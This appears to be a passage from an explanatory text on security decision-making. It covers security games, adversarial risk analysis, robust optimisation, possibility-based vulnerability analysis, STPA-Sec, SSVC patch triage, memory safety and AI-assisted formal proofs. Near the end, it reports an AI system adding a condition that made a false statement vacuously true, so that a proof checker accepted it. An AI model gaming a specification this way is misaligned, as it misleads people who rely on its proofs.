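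Randomising also has a disadvantage when attackers don't adapt. If 90% of attacks go to the first server whatever the company does, the expected loss per attack is 0.5 if the company always guards that server and 3.33 if it randomises. To decide whether to randomise, the company needs some idea of how likely its attackers are to adapt, which is again a probability.

The best division of a budget also depends on whether the danger comes from chance or from an opponent, as Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, proved for defences whose benefit grows in proportion to spending. Against chance, the defender should concentrate on the sites where money achieves most. Against an opponent, the defender should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. In an invented example, an incident does damage of 9 at site A or 12 at site B. The defender has three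 units of money, and each unit reduces the damage by 1 at A or by 2 at B:

| Allocation | Damage at A | Damage at B | Average, if both are equally likely | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to B | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| One unit to A, two to B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| In proportion to the original damage | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 8.6 |

Allocating everything to B is best against a storm that strikes at random, and the second allocation is best against an attacker. The proportional split, which Golany and colleagues describe as common practice, is not optimal in either case. In this example, it is worse than the second allocation on both measures.

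### Security games in the field

Most practical applications use a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using such a system, ARMOR, to plan checkpoints and dog patrols. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), ARMOR's developers found it especially hard to evaluate because attacks were rare. The police seized many more firearms and drugs after they introduced it, and they kept it for another ten years. Still, the extra seizures could have other causes, and people who carry drugs through an airport may not plan as terrorists do.

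Game theorists later built similar systems for US air marshals and the Coast Guard. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) explains that controlled experiments against real terrorists were not feasible. The developers ran their largest field evaluation with TRUSTS, which schedules patrols to catch fare dodgers on Los Angeles trains. Fare dodgers are much easier to study than terrorists because there are many of them and inspectors can count how many they catch.

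Researchers also lack data on what targets are worth. *GUARD* (2025) identifies this as the main obstacle to testing the methods on realistic problems. Many researchers generate games with random values instead, but such games tend to give the defender an unreasonable advantage.

Computer networks add a further difficulty, because defenders often want to confuse the attacker with decoys, while the standard theory assumes an attacker who never makes mistakes. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, replaced this attacker with one who usually prefers better targets but sometimes chooses worse ones. If target j is worth Uⱼ to the attacker, the probability of choosing it is proportional to

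e^(λUⱼ)

At λ = 0 the attacker chooses targets at random, and as λ grows the attacker gets closer to always choosing the best one. At λ = 1, the attacker is 2.7 times as likely to choose a target worth one point more than another.

Planning for mistakes improved the defender's results by 46% to 175% in simulated attacks on two networks with real vulnerabilities. The simulations covered 144 cases in which the defender had the wrong model of the attacker. The gain came mainly from ties, where several targets are equally attractive to the attacker. The researchers had expected it to come from spreading decoys more widely. In a tie, the standard solution assumes that the attacker picks the target that hurts the defender least. Suppose an attacker is indifferent between a server worth 2 to the company and one worth 10. The standard calculation gives a loss of 2, but an attacker who tosses a coin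 causes an average loss of 6. Ties are common on real networks because companies run many copies of the same machine. In one of the two simulated networks, three servers with the Log4Shell flaw were equally attractive.

Rahman and colleagues showed this improvement only in simulation, without human attackers. They calculated each target's value from CVSS severity scores, which were not designed to measure an attacker's profit.

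Many models of this type still need other probabilities. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), the defender chooses protections to minimise the attacker's chance of success along the best path through a network. This removes the threat term of the product formula, but the defender needs a success probability for every step of every path. If one path has steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the attacker succeeds 18% of the time. A second path with steps of 0.3 and 0.5 gives 15%. If the 0.4 should have been 0.3, the attacker's chance on the first path is only 13.5%, and the defender has strengthened the wrong path. The defender in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) also needs probabilities for the attacker's beliefs about where the defences are.

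### Simulating an attacker with uncertain goals

Classical game theory usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's goals and estimates, knows that the other side knows its own, and so on. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption. The defender models the attacker's decision and puts probability distributions on whatever is unknown, such as how much the attacker fears arrest. A computer draws a possible attacker from these distributions, finds that attacker's best choice, and repeats this many times. The defender uses the share of simulated attackers who choose an attack as the estimate of its probability. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) lists applications to piracy, ambushes and counterterrorism.

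*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a Spanish document-management firm with 60 employees and 90 computers, using a simplified case and disguised data. It treats fire as a random event and estimates its probability at about 2% a year from fire-brigade records. It also treats computer viruses as random, because most spread without targeting a particular victim. The deliberate threat is a competitor that might flood the firm's website with traffic to take its customers.

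The competitor could make up to 30 attempts, one a day. Each cost €792 and carried a 0.2% chance of detection. Detection would cost the competitor about €2.4 million. A successful attempt took the site down for about four hours, and the firm would lose its entire market share, worth €1.5 million, after five to eight days offline. By these figures, 30 successful attempts would bring the competitor about €1.2 million, at a cost of €24,000 and a 6% risk of detection. As these figures suggest, the competitor attacked in all 1,000 simulations when the firm had no protection. When the firm bought the strongest protection, the competitor never attacked. The best combination was that protection, which costs €12,000 a year, plus a firewall, a fire-detection system and comprehensive insurance.

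The method allows for deterrence, which a fixed attack probability does not, and it handles fires and attackers in the same calculation. But the result depends heavily on the competitor's assumed attitude to risk. With a cheaper protection costing €4,800, only about 3% of attempts would succeed. By the study's central figures, each attempt would earn the competitor about €1,200 on average and cost about €5,700, including the risk of detection. A competitor who cared only about average profit would not attack, but the simulated one attacked every time, presumably because Rios Insua and colleagues had assumed an attacker who likes taking risks.

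Rios Insua and colleagues also assume that the competitor will commit a crime whenever it pays, which most businesses probably wouldn't. An analyst can add a probability that the competitor would consider an attack at all, but if the firm has no protection, that number becomes the probability of an attack. The researchers acknowledge that many of their inputs are judgments and that the best few options scored almost the same (0.9954, 0.9950 and 0.9949), so they recommend checking how much the answer changes when the inputs do. They did not compare the simulated attacks with real ones.

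### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Robust optimisation, which Brown and Cox recommended for their attacker with two plans, requires only an uncertainty set of probability distributions. For each action, the defender finds the largest expected loss under any distribution in the set, then chooses the action for which that loss is smallest. If the set contains only one distribution, this is the same as minimising expected loss.

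In the two-server example, the best choice depends on the set of probabilities the company considers possible. Suppose the company is sure that between 50% and 90% of attacks will go to the first server. It should always guard that server, because its expected loss is then at most 2.5. If it is only sure that the share lies between 20% and 90%, the expected loss from always guarding the first server could reach 4. The best choice is then to randomise, guarding the first server with probability p = 2/3, which limits the expected loss to 3.33. In this example, randomising becomes the better choice once the lower limit falls below one-third. A company that knows nothing about the share also arrives at p = 2/3, as in the game.

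The defender therefore only has to say which shares are impossible, not which is most likely. Two experts who disagree about the best estimate may still agree on a wide range. But if the range is too narrow, an attacker can choose a share outside it. A company that relied on the 50% limit would lose 5 to an attacker who always chose the second server.

A probability range that is too wide leads to overspending. Suppose a safeguard costs $900,000 a year and prevents a $10 million breach, and the company knows only that the yearly probability of the breach is between 0 and 10%. The worst expected loss without the safeguard is $1 million a year, so the company should buy it. If the true probability is 1%, the company spends $900,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

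Some decision theorists prefer to minimise regret, the difference between the result of a choice and the best result that was available. In this example, buying the safeguard could waste $900,000, while not buying it could cost at most $100,000 more than buying it. Minimising the largest regret therefore means not buying. Both rules use the same range rather than a single probability, but they lead to opposite decisions, so the company also has to decide which kind of mistake it would rather avoid.

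### Possibility instead of probability

In *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, Eisenberg and Alderson (2026) propose a more radical change. They start from Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios, likelihoods and consequences but argue that the likelihoods can be possibilities instead of probabilities.

The probabilities of all outcomes, including the outcome that nothing happens, must add up to 1, but their possibilities need not. The most plausible outcome gets a possibility of 1, and the possibility that at least one of several events occurs is the largest of their separate possibilities. Normal operation can therefore have a possibility of 1 while an attack also has a high possibility. An analyst can assign a possibility to an attack that has never happened without lowering the possibility of any other outcome.

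Eisenberg and Alderson also distinguish two ways of treating consequences, as amounts or as categories such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Combining these with the two kinds of likelihood gives four types of analysis, which they call risk (probabilities and amounts), reliability (probabilities and categories), adversary (possibilities and amounts) and safety (possibilities and categories).

They illustrate the difference with an invented power grid that can suffer four kinds of blackout:

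| Blackout | Probability | Possibility | Energy not delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 15 MWh |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1,000 MWh |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 20 MWh |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 25 MWh |

The operator can afford to eliminate one of them. If a blackout of 20 MWh or more counts as unacceptable, the remaining vulnerability is:

| Blackout eliminated | Expected loss (risk) | Probability of an unacceptable blackout (reliability) | Worst case (adversary) | Possibility of an unacceptable blackout (safety) |
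|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.00 MWh** | 0.091 | 1,000 MWh | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.05 MWh | 0.090 | **25 MWh** | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.05 MWh | **0.041** | 1,000 MWh | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.05 MWh | 0.051 | 1,000 MWh | **0.25** |

Each measure recommends a different choice (in bold). Eisenberg and Alderson conclude that no single measure is correct and that organisations should use several. This advice is useful to anyone who assumes that expected loss summarises everything, but the operator still has to choose one blackout, and the theory provides no rule for choosing.

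The adversary measure also can't rank options that leave the worst case in place. It rates eliminating blackout 1, 3 or 4 the same as doing nothing, even though each would help customers. It therefore gives no guidance to an operator who can't afford to eliminate blackout 2. Eisenberg and Alderson acknowledge that their possibility measures produce many such ties.

Analysts also rely on likelihood when they choose scenarios. They can't list everything that could happen, so they leave out scenarios whose possibility is below some threshold. If the operator in the example ignored everything with a possibility of 0.01 or less, blackout 2 would drop out of the analysis and blackout 4 would become the one to eliminate under the adversary measure. Engineers who search for the worst attack on a power grid face the same problem when they decide how many components an attacker could destroy at once.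 Eisenberg and Alderson point out that changing that number slightly can produce a completely different set of critical components.

Taking the largest value also makes possibilities awkward for budgeting. The possibility of at least one attack is 0.5 whether a company faces one attack with a possibility of 0.5 or a hundred such attacks. The proposal has so far been illustrated only with made-up power grids, so it is too early to know whether it would improve decisions about IT security.

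### Starting from the consequences

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering for operators of critical infrastructure. The operator assumes that a skilled attacker will get into the network. The operator then chooses the few events it could not tolerate, maps the equipment and suppliers involved, works out how an attacker could cause each event, and changes the system so that the attack fails or does much less harm.

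In Idaho National Laboratory's 2007 Aurora test, engineers used remote commands to disconnect a large diesel generator from the grid and reconnect it at the wrong moment, which shook the machine apart. An operator could respond by improving its firewalls, but a separate protective relay that physically prevents a badly timed reconnection would work even against an intruder who controlled the network. The operator can justify the relay by knowing how generators break, without knowing who might want to break one. The operator must still ensure that the intruder cannot reprogram the relay.

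The method takes so much expert time that operators can apply it to only a few events. It also doesn't settle how to divide a budget among them. Suppose an operator finds two events that would each cost $500 million and could each be prevented for $5 million, but can afford to prevent only one this year. The events are equally severe, so the operator has to consider which attack is easier or more likely. If the operator bases the decision on average losses, paying to prevent either event implies that it has at least a 1% chance of happening over the equipment's lifetime. The evidence for the method comes mainly from pilot projects and worked cases, which show that engineers can find such protections but not how many attacks the protections prevent.

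STPA-Sec also starts from losses but concentrates on control. William Young and Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it from a method for analysing accidents. The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands they give and what information they get back. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. On a railway, for example, it would be dangerous to signal a train to proceed when another train is on the track. The analysts then look for ways this could happen. A sensor might fail, or an intruder might send the interlocking a false report that the track is clear. One safeguard, such as a second, independent way of detecting trains, may cover both cases, so the analysts don't need to know whether the cause will be an accident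 or an attack.

STPA-Sec can find dangers that arise when every component works as designed, which fault trees of broken parts can miss. However, it can produce a long list of scenarios without ranking them, so an owner who can't deal with all of them needs another way to set priorities. It also fits some losses, such as data theft, less well. An intruder can copy a hospital's records without changing any command, so an analysis of commands may overlook the theft unless the analysts deliberately include the flow of information.

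The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) applies a decision tree to the more routine problem of patching. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published it in 2019, with Jonathan Spring, later of CISA, as lead author. CISA's version asks four questions about a flaw:

- Are attackers already using it, has somebody published a way to use it, or neither?
- Could attackers automate the attack?
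- Would it give them partial or total control of the affected software?
- How much would an attack harm the organisation's mission and the public?

The answers can combine in 36 ways, and a table assigns each combination to one of four decisions, from "track" (patch on the normal schedule) to "act" (patch as soon as possible). Suppose attackers are already using a flaw, can automate the attack, and gain total control of the affected system. A hospital should "act" if patients' lives depend on that system. If the system only displays the canteen menu, the decision is one step less urgent.

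Unlike EPSS, SSVC involves no forecast. Most of the answers are facts that somebody can check, and a manager can see exactly which answer led to the decision. But the tree still depends on judgments about likelihood, because its designers had to decide how much more urgent a flaw becomes once attackers use it or can automate attacks on it. SSVC also does not rank flaws within a category, so a company with 500 flaws marked "act" and time to fix 50 needs another rule. In a small pilot by SSVC's developers, analysts agreed well on whether attackers were using a flaw but poorly on the harm to the mission and to safety, the part of the decision that depends most on the individual organisation.

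### Removing a whole class of flaws

Software developers can sometimes make a whole type of flaw impossible, without having to predict which flaw an attacker will use. Memory-safety errors are the most important example. In languages such as C, a program can write past the end of the space reserved for some data, and an attacker can exploit this to run their own commands. Languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these errors automatically.

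Google began writing much of the new code for its Android operating system in memory-safe languages but left most of the old code alone. It reported that memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The yearly number of these errors also dropped, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall only because people found more flaws of other kinds. Google changed other things in those years too, so the switch in languages may not explain the whole drop. Memory safety also doesn't prevent attacks like Log4Shell, which worked even though Log4j was written in Java, a memory-safe language, because the program processed the attacker's text as its developers had designed it to.

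Developers can also keep the existing code and prove that it has no such errors. This used to take experts years, but AI has greatly reduced the effort. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem, and had found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) notes that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on unusual inputs to see whether they crash. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, far more than people could read, but a computer can check every step.

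Unlike a test of this kind, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, a proof covers every input it is stated for, so an attacker's choice among those inputs cannot break the proven property. In the earlier example of a program that fails on one number out of 4.3 billion, nobody could prove the program correct for all inputs until somebody fixed the fault.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs for the "123 secure libraries" show only that 239 test programs that call the libraries finish without a crash or a memory error. They apply to inputs below 64 MB, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. The proofs do not cover applications that use other parts of a library or feed it a larger file, or faults in a real processor, such as the one behind the Spectre attack on the proven seL4 system.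 When developers change a library, somebody has to check whether the proof still works.

Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux. Like Claude's proofs, this proof is about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

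When a proof concerns a description of the program instead, the description may be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that when leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems, nearly all were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the code. The statement to be proved can also be faulty. In one case, an AI system had to translate the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). It added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement became true but meaningless, and a proof checker would accept it. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but anyone can check the example.

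Many security requirements are harder to state correctly than "the program does not crash." A login page that accepts every password can run without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. Before anyone can rule them out by proof, someone has to write the rule down. Even a correct login page will still admit a criminal who has an employee's password.
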